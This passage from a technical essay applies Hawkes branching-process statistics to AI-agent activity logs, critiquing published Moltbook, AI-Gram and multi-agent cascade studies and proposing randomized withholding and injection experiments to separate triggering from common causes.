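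The weakness of this test is circular reasoning. The probabilities come from a model in which background events arrive independently at a constant rate, so the draw tends to produce events that look independent. Suppose a news item makes five people write to an agent 15 seconds apart, after a quiet period. All five turns are background events. With the same μ, n and mean delay as before, the model assigns these probabilities:

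| Turn | Intensity per hour | Probability of background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 0.07 |

On average, a draw keeps only 1.5 of the five, so most of the burst is counted as triggering instead of background. Regular arrivals also become harder to detect. If a draw keeps each tick of a timer with probability 0.4, the variance-to-mean ratio in long windows rises from 0 to 0.6.

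A ratio clearly different from 1 is still useful evidence against independence, because it appears despite this bias, but a ratio near 1 is only very weak evidence that the arrivals are independent. To decide what counts as near 1, the analyst can simulate logs from the fitted model and repeat the fitting and drawing on them. The draw can also avoid assuming Poisson arrivals. Wheatley and colleagues let the probability that an event is background depend on the time since the last background event, so the draw can preserve regular or bunched arrivals.

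### Comparing agents with time-shifted copies

To test whether agents' background events are independent, the analyst counts each agent's events in equal windows and correlates the counts. Suppose two agents each receive an average of three requests of their own per hour, and an average of one news item per hour wakes both. The two sets of requests and the news items arrive as independent Poisson processes. Each agent's hourly count has a variance of 3 + 1 = 4. The covariance is 1, because the agents share only the news items, so the correlation is 1/4 = 0.25. If the agents were independent, the correlation over 400 hours would have a standard error of about 1/√400 = 0.05, so the expected correlation of 0.25 is about five standard errors above zero.

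The formula for the standard error assumes that one hour's count does not predict the next, but in real logs it often does. Also, two agents that are both busier in the afternoon will have correlated counts even without a shared event. To handle both problems, the analyst can shift one agent's series by whole days and recompute the correlation for each shift. Each shifted copy keeps the daily pattern and the agent's own bunching, but no longer lines up with the shared events. The analyst then compares the real correlation with the mean and spread of the correlations from the shifted copies. A 400-hour log allows only about 16 such shifts, so a longer log makes the comparison more reliable.

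The best window width depends on how quickly the agents react. If a shared item wakes both agents instantly, the correlation is 0.25 in windows of any width, and minute-long windows are much more sensitive because there are 24,000 of them in 400 hours. But if one agent reads the item up to 30 minutes after the other, minute-long windows miss almost every match. Hourly windows still catch three quarters of them and give a correlation of about 0.19.

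With many agents, the total count is more sensitive to dependence than any single pair is. If ten agents each average three arrivals of their own per hour and one that all ten share, the total has a mean of 40 and a variance of 30 + 10² = 130. The variance-to-mean ratio is 3.25, compared with 1 for independent agents. Shifting each agent's series by a different number of days shows how much of the excess comes from bunching within agents.

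These comparisons should include only background events, because agents that respond to each other have correlated totals even without a shared cause. Recorded origins are much better for this purpose than drawn background events, because when two agents react to the same item, the draw will usually attribute the slower agent's reaction to the faster agent and discard it.

### What to fit when independence fails

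The pattern of the failure suggests which model to try next.

| Pattern | Model |
|---|---|
| Regular events at known times | the timer's recorded schedule |
| Regular or bunched events, with gaps that do not predict each other | renewal arrivals |
| Busy and quiet periods that last for many events | a Cox process or a smoothly varying rate |
| Several agents busy at the same times | a recorded common cause, or a shared random rate |
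| Requests that follow agents' outputs | people as an additional series in the branching matrix |

In a renewal process, the gaps between background events are independent but need not be exponential. The background rate depends on the time w since the last background event:

μ(w) = f(w)/(1 − F(w)),

where f is the density of the gaps and F(w) is the share of gaps shorter than w. For an agent with a somewhat irregular 30-minute timer, the rate is near zero just after a check and rises steeply as half an hour approaches. For a person who sends requests in bursts, it is highest right after a request.

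Fitting this model is harder because the log does not record which event was the last background one. Wheatley and colleagues extend the EM method to average over the events it could have been. In simulations with 500 events and n = 0.5, their estimates of n were off by at most 0.04 on average. The shape of the arrivals was harder to estimate when most events were triggered. At n = 0.9, only about 50 of the 500 events were background, and for regular arrivals with κ = 1.5 the estimated shape was too low by 0.29 on average.

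The renewal model suits a single agent or source. Merging several agents' timers does not generally produce another renewal process, because the next event depends on when each agent last woke. *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (Cui, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) proposes versions in which an outside factor can also restart the background rate. Such a factor could represent a change to the agents' instructions. The paper derives formulas for expected event counts and applies them to maintenance schedules.

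In a Cox process, the background rate itself varies at random. Given the rate, events arrive independently, so two events close together suggest that the rate was high, not that one caused the other. The variance of a count is its mean plus the variance of the rate integrated over the counting period. For example, if the rate in any given hour is equally likely to be one or three per hour, hourly counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 + 1 = 3. Because the variance can't be less than the mean, a Cox process can describe bunching but not regular heartbeats.

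If the same varying rate drives two agents, their hourly counts have a correlation of 1/3, although neither agent affects the other. The correlation falls below 0.01 in one-minute windows. If shared events instead wake both agents instantly, the correlation is the same at every window width. Comparing several widths can therefore help to distinguish a common busy period from a common trigger.

*Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) combines a background rate that drifts at random with ordinary triggering, and it includes a corrected residual test. Wheatley and colleagues describe a simpler method that estimates a varying background rate by spreading each event's background probability over nearby times. The analyst has to choose how widely to spread it. If the spread is too narrow, the background rate follows individual cascades and the model counts triggered events as background.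 A better fit from either model doesn't prove that the extra variation came from outside the group.

### The gap test on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether the actions of Moltbook agents follow a Poisson process. They took the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end of their data, pooled the 545,833 gaps between successive actions, and fitted a single exponential distribution. They rejected the exponential fit (D = 0.42, p ≈ 0). About 26% of the gaps were shorter than one second, and they concluded that the agents run in scripted bursts.

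Pooling alone can produce such a result. Suppose one agent acts once per hour and another 100 times per hour, both as Poisson processes. Of every 101 pooled gaps, 100 have a mean of 0.6 minutes and one has a mean of 60 minutes. The pooled mean is 120/101 = 1.19 minutes, and the standard deviation is 8.4 minutes. The coefficient of variation is therefore about 7, compared with 1 for an exponential distribution, and D is about 0.24. With one agent at 1,000 actions per hour and three at one per hour, D rises to about 0.47, above the Moltbook value. The test therefore rejects the implausible hypothesis that all 100 agents are Poisson with the same rate.

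The p-value adds little. With this many gaps, the usual 5% threshold for D is about 0.002, so even a trivial difference would lead to rejection.

The paper argues that an agent's actions should form a Poisson process because the agent reads posts from many independent agents and decides on each post separately. This assumes that the agents are independent, which is what a test should check. It also assumes that agents watch the feed continuously at a steady rate, but the paper describes agents that check every 30 minutes and daily volumes that changed dramatically.

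Other figures in the paper are better evidence of bursts. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A Poisson process with a constant rate and that median gap would produce that many actions in about 17 minutes, so the agent's actions came in bursts unless its account was active for only about that long. The paper's classification of agents by regularity is less informative. It labels 99 of the 100 agents irregular because their coefficient of variation is above 0.7, but a Poisson process has a coefficient of 1 and would receive the same label.

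Even clear bursts would not show that background events depend on each other, because the test counts every post and comment, including replies to other agents. An agent that wakes once and writes ten comments also adds nine very short gaps, even though the comments belong to a single turn. A better test would group actions into turns, keep only the turns that no other agent prompted, and test each agent against its own rate.

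### The test for a four-hour rhythm

Eziz tested whether activity on Moltbook rises and falls on a four-hour cycle. Early commentators had suggested that agents check in about every four hours, and a shared schedule would produce such a cycle. The test used 220,461 events from the longest unbroken stretch of the archive, which lasted 63.5 hours. It treats each event's time within the four-hour cycle as a direction, like the hand of a clock, and averages the directions. The length of the average, r, is 0 if the events are evenly spread and 1 if they all fall at the same point in the cycle.

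The result was r = 0.031. If the rate follows a smooth wave, it varies by only about 6% above and below its average. The Rayleigh test, which checks for any departure from an even spread, uses the statistic Z = N·r². Here Z was about 210, with a p-value of 5 in a million. Eziz rightly concludes that the result is statistically significant but too small to indicate strong synchronisation. A separate frequency analysis of the activity also found no dominant four-hour rhythm.

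The significance is doubtful because the test assumes that the events are independent. Comments that arrive in a burst land at nearly the same point on the circle, but the test counts each one as separate evidence. If the events came in tight bursts of 70, there would be only about 3,150 independent arrivals, and the same r would give Z = 3.0 and p = 0.05. A perfectly constant rate would also come out as highly significant, because the 63.5-hour record is not a whole number of four-hour cycles. It would give r ≈ 0.008 and, with this many events, Z ≈ 13.

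Eziz also used simulations to find how strong a rhythm must be for the test to detect it. The test detected the weakest simulated rhythm, with an r of about 0.1, at least 80% of the time. The simulations do not show whether it could detect a weaker one. For truly independent events, a simple calculation puts the detection limit at about r = 0.005, far below the observed value.

A small r is evidence only against a strong four-hour schedule that the agents share. If every agent had a strict four-hour timer but a different starting time, the directions would cancel and r would be close to zero. A shared 30-minute timer would also give an r close to zero, because it produces eight equally spaced peaks in the four-hour cycle. The Moltbook archive doesn't record when each agent woke. With those times, an analyst could calculate r separately for each agent. A strict four-hour timer would give a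 value near 1 regardless of its starting time, and comparing the directions between agents would show whether they woke together.

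## Separating triggering from common causes

Suppose people send requests to a group of agents that never react to each other, so the true n is 0. The requests arrive independently, but the hourly rate is either 2 or 8, with equal probability, depending on how busy the people are. The hourly counts have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5 + 9 = 14, where the 9 comes from the changing rate. The variance-to-mean ratio is 2.8, and the count-based formula gives n = 1 − √(1/2.8) = 0.40.

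Cutting the links between the agents would not change the load, but an operator who trusted this estimate would expect it to fall by 40%.

### Why the fit does not reveal the error

Trying several window lengths does not separate triggering from a common cause in this example. The formula gives 0.12 with ten-minute windows and 0.40 with both one-hour and four-hour windows. A real Hawkes process also produces a rise followed by a plateau. If each rate lasted a day instead of an hour, daily windows would give 0.85.

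The error also grows with traffic. When nothing triggers anything and the rate is constant within each window,

variance / mean = 1 + m·c²,

where m is the mean count and c is the standard deviation of the rate divided by its mean, here 3/5. If the rates were 20 and 80 per hour, c would be the same but the formula would give n = 0.77. A busy system therefore needs a more accurate model of its background than a quiet one.

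Likelihood fits have the same weakness. Wheatley and colleagues simulated Hawkes processes whose background rate rose and fell in one slow wave between 0.5 and 2.5, then fitted a model with a constant background. The algorithm usually converged in fewer than 100 iterations, but it overestimated n, by more than 0.6 when the true value was 0.1 and by about 0.1 when it was 0.5. When there is little real triggering, the fitted delays can become long enough to account for the wave. When there is more, the delays have to be short to match the quick reactions, and short delays can't explain a slow wave.

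### Events missing from the log

Lost events lower the estimate instead. Suppose n is 0.6 and the log keeps each event with probability one half. Random loss halves the amount by which the variance-to-mean ratio exceeds 1, so the ratio falls from 6.25 to 3.625 and the formula gives about 0.47. If the log keeps one event in ten, the formula gives 0.19. An analyst who knows the share kept can correct the ratio by subtracting 1, dividing by that share and adding 1 back.

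Missing events can also bias estimates based on recorded parents. With half the events missing, each logged event has only 0.3 logged children on average, but 60% of logged events still carry a parent's identifier, whether or not the parent is in the log. Counting those identifiers gives the correct average of 0.6 children per event, whereas counting only pairs with both events in the log halves it. Operators who need to save storage can keep or drop whole cascades at random, which leaves both the variance-to-mean ratio and the number of children per event unchanged on average.

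These corrections assume that log entries are lost at random. If a logger drops entries mainly when the system is busy, it removes the bursts and lowers the estimate further.

### Rounded times, batches, retries and ranked feeds

Filimonov and Sornette tested the effect of bundling logged events by the second and then spreading each bundle over a much shorter interval, such as a millisecond. They simulated a Poisson process with seven events per second, and the fit gave n ≈ 0.86. A Hawkes process with n = 0.5 and the same total rate gave the same value, so the estimate no longer depended on the real amount of triggering. The value is about 6/7 because the first event in each bundle of seven looks like background and the other six look triggered. Spreading the events over the full second removes the bias but also erases their order within that second.

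Batch execution has a similar effect. If requests arrive at 30 per hour and the software starts all waiting requests every ten minutes, an average batch holds five turns. By the same arithmetic, a fit could give n ≈ 0.8 even with no triggering. Batching only delays the turns, so counts over several hours remain close to Poisson and the count-based estimate stays near 0. A large gap between the two estimates therefore suggests batching or rounding. Logging when each request arrived, as well as when its turn started, removes the problem.

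Retries are real triggering, but a failed attempt triggers them rather than another agent. If one attempt in five fails and the software retries it, each attempt triggers 0.2 further attempts on average. If each successful turn also triggers an average of 0.6 turns by other agents, a log of attempts has n = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Giving every attempt at the same turn a common identifier lets the analyst count the turn once. Retries can also spread a common shock over time, since an outage makes many agents fail together and retry after similar delays.

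A ranked feed is harder to classify. If the platform's staff put a post at the top, many agents may comment on it within minutes without reading each other's comments, and the ranking is a common cause of those comments. But if the feed ranks posts higher when they have more comments, each comment makes the post more visible and so leads to more comments. Earlier comments then trigger later ones, even though no agent reacts to their text and no reply link records the connection. An analyst needs the ranking rule and a record of what each agent saw to tell the two cases apart.

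### The dispute over financial markets

Whether markets appear to run close to n = 1 also depends on how a changing background is separated from real triggering. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied changes in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, of an S&P 500 futures contract from 1998 to 2010. They fitted exponential delays in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, short enough to treat the background as constant. The average n rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to 0.7–0.8 from 2007. Their residual tests rejected 0.12% of the ten-minute fits, 13% of the 30-minute fits and more than half of the one-hour fits, so the assumption of a constant background quickly failed as the windows grew longer. They thought their estimates of n were probably too low, because short windows leave out reactions to events before the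 window.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a power law to the same contract in two-month windows, after removing the average daily pattern. They found n close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the earlier result, they simulated processes with n = 1 in which the fastest reactions became faster over the years, then applied the earlier method, with its 30-minute windows and exponential delays. The resulting estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the 2012 estimates.

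Their power law has a very long tail, with an exponent of about 0.15. If the shortest delay is 3 seconds, about 38% of reactions come more than 30 minutes after the event. If it is 0.01 seconds, only 16% do. A method that covers only the first half hour would therefore measure more triggering as the shortest delay fell, even if n stayed the same. But with a shortest delay of 3 seconds, the same curve implies that about 15% of reactions come after more than two months of trading hours, so part of the estimate of n comes from extrapolation.

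In their reply, Filimonov and Sornette pointed out that subtracting the average daily pattern leaves the differences between days, and daily activity varied by a factor of two to five within two months. They simulated several kinds of changing activity and fitted a Hawkes model with a power-law shape and a constant background.

| Simulated data | True n | Fitted n |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves with different n | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
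| Two halves with different n | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Two halves with background rates 40% apart | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two halves with background rates 60% apart | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Poisson events, with each day's rate taken from the market | 0 | about 1 |
| Hawkes events, with each day's background taken from the market | 0.3 | often above 1 |

The fitted value can be higher than the true n of either half because the model treats the change between them as extra bunching. The residual tests did not reject the Hawkes model for the Poisson events. In the last row, the fitted exponent was between 0.1 and 0.3, similar to the real market's, so a changing background could produce even the long tail.

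On 18 September 2007, the US central bank set its interest rate at 4.75% when investors had expected 5%, and trading jumped at once. The cause was outside the market, but a model whose background rate follows the average daily pattern attributes much of the jump to price changes triggering each other.

As the example with rates of 2 and 8 shows, changes in the background rate can explain why Hardiman and Bouchaud's count-based estimate also approached 1. Bundled timestamps can't easily explain it, because they hardly affect counts over long windows.

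In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) let the background rate vary over time and chose how flexible to make it using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. With this model, they strongly rejected n = 1 for the markets they studied.

The evidence now favours substantial short-term triggering over a market permanently at n = 1. However, a flexible background rate can also absorb real reactions that take hours or days, so rejecting n = 1 depends partly on treating slow changes as external. Event times alone can't show whether a busy week came from news or from traders still reacting to the week before.

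### Influence or similarity

Connected agents may also behave similarly because they share traits. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) describes the general problem. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is the influence of one person's behaviour on another's.

Their argument starts with a trait that the researcher can't observe and that affects both who becomes friends and what people do. Friends tend to have similar traits, so one person's action is evidence about a friend's trait and helps to predict what the friend will do, even if neither influences the other. Looking only at the friend's later actions doesn't solve the problem, because the trait persists. Controlling for observed traits solves it only if they capture every way that similarity affects both friendships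 and behaviour.

For agents, the trait can be the model, the prompt, the memory or a combination. Suppose 40 agents run on the same model, half with a prompt about security and half with one about finance. Each agent can read posts only from agents with the same prompt. In any hour, each subject has fresh news with probability 0.2. An agent posts with probability 0.5 if there is news on its subject and 0.05 if there isn't, and it ignores what other agents write.

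Each agent posts in 14% of hours. When one security agent posts, any other security agent has a 37% chance of posting in the same hour, while a finance agent's chance is still 14%. Comparing linked with unlinked agents therefore suggests strong influence, even though the agents don't influence each other.

An operator can separate triggering from common causes more easily than the researchers Shalizi and Thomas had in mind, because the operator can record each agent's model, prompt and inputs. It can then compare agents that match on all of these but differ in whether they can read each other, ideally because the software assigned the links at random. Outside researchers often lack this information. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of Moltbook agents name their model in their profile.

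### Modelling the outside causes

The weakest remedy is to let the background rate vary smoothly over time. This removed the bias in simulations by Wheatley and colleagues, though conditions were favourable, since the mean reaction took 0.1 time units and the background wave took 250. It should also work well for agents that reply to each other within seconds and receive more requests in the afternoon. But when one agent acts ten minutes after another, this method can't separate a reply from a reaction to the same news item.

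Some analysts instead stretch and compress time so that the background becomes constant, then fit an ordinary Hawkes process. Filimonov and Sornette warn that this also distorts the delays, since a five-minute reaction becomes longer in a busy period than in a quiet one. They found the method gave reasonable estimates when the background changed slowly and weakly, but not when it changed strongly.

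Measured outside inputs are better because the analyst doesn't have to guess which changes came from outside. The background rate can depend on how many people are logged in, when new tasks are released or when news arrives. In the example with rates of 2 and 8, a record of which hours were busy would solve the problem, because the counts within each type of hour are Poisson.

An imperfect record leaves much of the error. If the record is right for 90% of the hours in each state, removing the average for each recorded type reduces the extra variance from 9 to 3.24. The formula then gives n = 0.22 instead of 0.40, although the true value is 0.

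The input must also be external to the agents' activity. Agents write the comments on a platform's front page, so a model that treats the number of comments as an outside cause will count some triggered actions as background, even if that number predicts activity very well.

### Dated changes to Moltbook's instructions

A change to a platform at a known time gives stronger evidence because it alters one possible cause while much else stays the same. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instructions, saved between 30 January and 5 March 2026, to date the six changes to them. They measured activity in the seven days before and after each change, except the last, which had only four days of data after it.

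| Date in 2026 | Change | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | at most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | no visible effect |
| 5 February | check-in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | limits on an agent's first 24 hours | actions on the first day: 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
| 14 February | ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | cryptocurrency posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
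| 25 February | a maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| about 1 March | complete redesign of the heartbeat instructions | posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The change of 5 February also helps to explain Eziz's test for a four-hour rhythm. The test used data from the week before, when the instructions told agents to check in every four hours. The rhythm was still weak, which suggests that the agents started their timers at different times or did not follow the schedule closely.

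The March redesign replaced an eight-step checklist with four steps. It made replies to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to this last instruction.

The timing makes it plausible that the redesign had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The researchers date the redesign to about 1 March but split the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new version. Posting was also unusually high before the redesign, having more than doubled after the change of 25 February. The later figure of 17,616 a day is still 45% above the level before that increase, so part of the fall may be the end of a temporary surge. The redesign also changed several instructions together, so the data can't show which one mattered.

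The redesign does not identify n either. The total rate is μ/(1 − n), so it halves if the background rate μ halves while n stays the same, or if n falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while μ stays the same. The instruction not to post without a reason could reduce background posts, and the new priority for replies could change how strongly agents respond to each other. Replies did not obviously increase. Authors took part in 13.1% of the threads under their own posts before the change and 12.7% after it.

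Ignoring such a change can make an estimate of n far too high. Suppose posts arrive as a Poisson process, averaging 33,868 a day for half the days in a log and 17,616 a day for the other half. The daily counts have a variance-to-mean ratio of about 2,570, so the formula gives n = 0.98 even though there is no triggering. Analysts should fit the periods before and after a known change separately, or at least give each its own background rate.

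After agents began checking in more often on 5 February, the share of posts that received a comment fell by almost two thirds. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the number of posts growing faster than the agents' capacity to comment. If so, the average number of comments that a post triggers depends on how many other posts agents could comment on instead, so an n measured at one level of activity may not apply at another.

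Moltbook could have turned any of these changes into an experiment by having its server give the new instructions to a random half of the agents. Outside news and daily rhythms would then have affected both halves equally. The comparison would still have understated the total effect, because agents with the old instructions would also have had fewer new posts to respond to.

### Hiding messages at random times

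An operator can measure how much activity depends on interaction by withholding agents' outputs from each other at random times, while people, timers and outside feeds continue as usual. Because the times are random, busy periods are as likely to be chosen as quiet ones. If the group produces 5 events per hour when agents can see each other's outputs and 2 when they can't, the triggered share is (5 − 2)/5 = 60%, provided that withholding the outputs changes nothing else.

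The group needs time to settle after each switch. With n = 0.6 and a mean delay of five minutes, about 9% of the difference in rates remains half an hour after the links return, and less than 1% after an hour. Four-hour blocks with the first hour discarded would therefore work well. With 100 usable hours in each condition, the 95% interval for the triggered share is roughly 50% to 70%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the hours with links, when cascades make the counts vary more.

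When messages between agents are hidden, each agent still reacts to its own actions. In the earlier example of two agents with 5 events per hour, 60% of events were triggered, and 43% were triggered directly by the other agent. With messages hidden, the first agent would still produce 2.5 events per hour from people's requests and its own follow-ups. The experiment would therefore give 50% as the share of activity that exists only because the agents interact, including each agent's follow-ups to what the other prompted.

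The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet. An agent that gets no answer may repeat its request or write to a shared file instead. People may notice the silence and send more requests. If these responses raise the rate without links from 2 to 2.5 per hour, the measured share drops from 60% to 50%. Agents may also duplicate work because they never see the message that it is finished.

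Delaying messages is a gentler alternative. The software can deliver some messages immediately and hold others, chosen at random, for ten minutes. Reactions to a delayed message should come about ten minutes later, while reactions to a news item that both agents read should come at the usual time.

### Injecting single messages

The other experiment adds events instead of removing links: the operator injects a message at a random moment and counts every event that follows from it. If n is 0.6, the mean cascade has 2.5 events, including the injected one. With 100 injections, the standard error of this mean is about 0.31, which gives a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.1 events. Since n = 1 − 1/(mean cascade size), the interval for n is roughly 0.47 to 0.68.

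To get this precision, the operator has to know which events descend from the injection, either by recording each event's parent or by running the test in a copy of the system with no other traffic. In a live system without parent records, the operator has to compare event counts in the hour after each injection with counts in control hours without one. At five events per hour, ordinary variation almost hides the effect. With 100 injections and 100 control hours, the interval for n runs from 0 to about 0.75. Control hours require no injections, so the operator can use many more of them and narrow the interval to about 0.25 to 0.73. Matching the precision of the traced experiment with equal numbers of injections and control hours would take about 650 of each.

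A common cause can't create a false effect here, because the random timing makes the injections independent of it. The result can still mislead if the injected messages are unlike real ones. For example, test messages that contain direct questions will get more replies than routine status reports. Taking the text, sender and recipients from past messages makes the injections more representative, although agents may ignore a message they recognise as a repeat. A second set of injections with no meaningful content would show how much of the response comes just from waking an agent.

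Converting cascade size to n also assumes that every event triggers the same number of others on average. That assumption fails on Moltbook, where a post drew about 1.6 direct comments and a comment only 0.13. The operator would have to inject posts and comments separately and count the direct replies to each.

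## What studies of AI agents have measured

Most published figures on how AI agents trigger one another come from records of ordinary activity, without hidden or injected messages. None of these figures is a branching ratio for actions, though some look alarming, such as a reproduction number of 4.13 for image themes or a claim that teams of agents work close to the critical point. A reproduction number is the average number of new cases that one case produces, so a value above 1 should mean growth, as it does for a branching ratio. But the reproduction numbers in these studies can exceed 1 even when no agent affects another.

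### Reproduction numbers for themes and topics

*AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) studied an image-sharing platform with 1,007 agents, where no humans post. Each agent has a written persona describing its style and favourite subjects. After each pause of 10 to 45 minutes, the agent sees recent posts from the accounts it follows and up to ten random posts, then decides whether to post, comment, reply with an image or do something else.

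To measure how themes spread, Shin converted each posted image into a numerical vector, grouped similar vectors into 90 clusters and treated each cluster as a theme. Shin then counted each theme's adopters, meaning the other agents that posted an image in the cluster within 48 hours of the cluster's first image. Shin multiplied this count by three, to allow for spread that the data might miss, and called the result R₀. The mean R₀ was 4.13, and half the themes had an R₀ above 1.

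Without the multiplication, the mean is about 1.4 adopters per theme. One adopter gives a value of 3, so a value above 1 means only that at least one other agent posted a similar image within two days, as Shin acknowledges. Shin also reports a robustness check in which at least 70% of themes are above 1 for any multiplier of two or more and any window of 48 hours or longer. This contradicts the main result of 50%, which used a multiplier of three and a window of 48 hours.

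Even if every adopter took the theme from the first post, directly or through others, the mean cascade would have 2.4 events. This corresponds to n = 1 − 1/2.4 = 0.58, which does not show runaway growth.

Shin also warns that frequent posting and random posts in the feed can produce coincidences that look like adoption. The clustering makes this likely. Shin chose one cluster for every 30 posts, and the method assigns every post to a cluster, so an average theme has about 30 posts whether or not agents copied each other. If the 29 posts after the first arrived at an even pace over six weeks, 1.4 of them would fall within 48 hours of it. Shin also tested whether agents' images became more like those of the agents they interacted with than like those of random agents, and found no shift, which further weakens the case for copying.

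The platform's reply links are better evidence. The agents produced 6,255 posts and 4,684 image replies, so each image drew 0.43 image replies on average. The longest chain had 60 image replies, so replies can prompt further replies. This average combines replies to posts with replies to replies, and on Moltbook the average number of replies per post and the average number per reply differed by a factor of more than ten.

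Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, studied how topics spread between communities on Moltbook. They searched 370,737 posts from the platform's first 12 days for references to 47 capabilities, ranging from ordinary software tools to prompt injection (manipulating an agent into ignoring its instructions). In their model, a community becomes active when an agent there mentions a capability and inactive when the discussion stops.

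This is the SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model from epidemiology. If f is the share of communities that are active, β the rate at which active communities activate others and γ the rate at which they go quiet, then new activations are proportional to βf(1 − f) and endings to γf. The two balance when 1 − f = γ/β, so

R₀ = β/γ = 1/(1 − f).

Zerhoudi and colleagues use this formula but define f as the share of agents that had mentioned the capability by the end of the 12 days. For prompt injection, that was 1,586 of the 18,350 agents that mentioned any capability, which gives the reported value of 1.09. They interpret this as new communities picking up references faster than existing ones drop them. But the calculation doesn't use communities, and, as they note, any mention gives a value above 1 by construction.

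A cumulative share also grows with time, even when nothing spreads. If agents mention a subject independently, all at the same constant rate, doubling the observation period squares the result, so 1.09 after 12 days becomes about 1.2 after 24.

The paper's timing test is more informative. The researchers shuffled the references' timestamps 1,000 times, keeping each agent in the communities where it had posted. In the categories they called benign and dual-use, the real references showed timing patterns that chance is unlikely to explain. The risky category, which includes prompt injection, showed no such pattern (p = 0.993), so the timing gives no evidence that those references spread from agent to agent. In the other two categories, outside news or operators giving their agents similar prompts could also explain the patterns.

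*Behind the Prompt* also reports that the spread persists even if transmission falls by 70%. It states that a 30% cut in transmission lowers R₀ by 30%, which would take the dual-use value from 3.53 to 2.47. But it reports a value of 2.01, which is the result of the formula if f falls by 30% instead. Calculated that way, R₀ stays above 1 however large the cut. Under the stated rule, a 70% cut would lower R₀ for the risky category from 1.26 to 0.38.

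### Comments that follow other comments

Mukherjee and colleagues studied actions instead of topics, examining what followed 7,032 comments by ten very active agents in 30 days of Moltbook data. Depending on the agent, 0–6% of the comments got a direct reply, but 36–100% were followed by another agent's comment on the same post. The researchers conclude that comments often trigger further actions even when nobody replies to them.

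That may be true, but a later comment on the same post is weak evidence for it. Three of the ten agents were active in a community with 4,332 comments on 11 posts, or about 394 per post. If 394 agents each commented once on a post without reading the other comments, 393 of those comments would still be followed by another.

The follow-up counts also overlap. They add up to about 84,000 for those three agents, but the community has only 4,332 comments, so on average each comment was counted as a follow-up to nearly 20 earlier ones. The expectation-maximisation method avoids this by dividing each event among its possible parents.

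One X account, which the paper says belongs to Moltbook's creator, is linked to 2,328 of the 11,874 agents, including at least three of the ten. If these agents share prompts or schedules, they could comment on the same posts without triggering one another.

Direct replies give a firmer lower bound on triggering. About 2% of the ten agents' comments got a direct reply, compared with 9.6% of all comments in Eziz's first-week archive. Mukherjee and colleagues found a median reply delay of 52 minutes in Moltbook's largest community, while Eziz found a median of 4.55 seconds for the whole platform. The datasets cover different periods and samples, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A five-minute follow-up time is long enough for Eziz's data but would miss more than half of the replies in the largest community.

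The researchers also found 5,479 bursts in which at least five agents commented or voted on the same post within ten minutes. Posts with a burst received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one. Part of this difference is circular, because the comments and votes in the burst count towards the engagement.

### Cascade sizes and the critical point

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* has a more detailed record of which events led to others. The researchers gave teams of 8 to 512 agents tasks in coding, question answering, planning and reasoning. An event is one step in the agents' joint work, such as delegating a subtask or revising, contradicting or merging claims. The data link each claim to the earlier claims it refers to, so the researchers could trace every event in a cascade back to the cascade's first claim.

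The largest cascade had 1,320 events. Among cascades of at least eight events, about 30% of the total, a truncated power law described the sizes better than the alternatives:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) · e^(−x/x_c).

The exponent α determines how quickly larger sizes become rarer, and x_c is the size at which the decline becomes sharper. For total cascade size, α was 2.22.

The researchers explain these sizes with a branching process, in which λ is the expected number of new claims per selected claim. They write that coordination "operates near criticality but remains finite". Their argument about λ is theoretical and is based on reinforcement and limits to growth, not on a count of new claims per selected claim.

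A heavy tail, meaning that very large cascades are much more common than under an exponential distribution, does not establish that a system is near critical. In the basic Hawkes process, the sizes of large cascades approximately follow

P(x) ∝ x^(−3/2) · e^(−x/x_c), with x_c = 1/(n − 1 − ln n).

A subcritical process therefore also produces a truncated power law. Its distance from the critical point determines the cutoff, which is about 9 events at n = 0.6, 43 at n = 0.8 and 187 at n = 0.9. At n = 1 there is no cutoff.

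The exponent of 2.22 also fits poorly with a simple critical process. Such a process has an infinite mean cascade size at the critical point, which requires an exponent of 2 or less. With an exponent of 2.22, the mean would be finite even without a cutoff. However, the limits on real teams could distort the estimate, and the exponents for individual types of event range from 1.82 to 3.07 across tasks and communication networks.

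Heavy tails can also arise without branching. Suppose each task is a sequence of steps, with a small, constant chance of stopping after each step. If that chance is the same for every task, long sequences are exponentially rare. But if it varies between tasks according to a gamma distribution with shape 1.22, the pooled lengths have a power-law tail with exponent about 2.22. The study pools different tasks, team sizes and networks, so this kind of variation is plausible.

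The paper itself gives another explanation. In its model, agents prefer claims that have already attracted work, and the researchers say this preference alone produces scale-free patterns, which have no typical size. A claim's expected number of further children then depends on how many it already has, which the basic Hawkes process doesn't allow.

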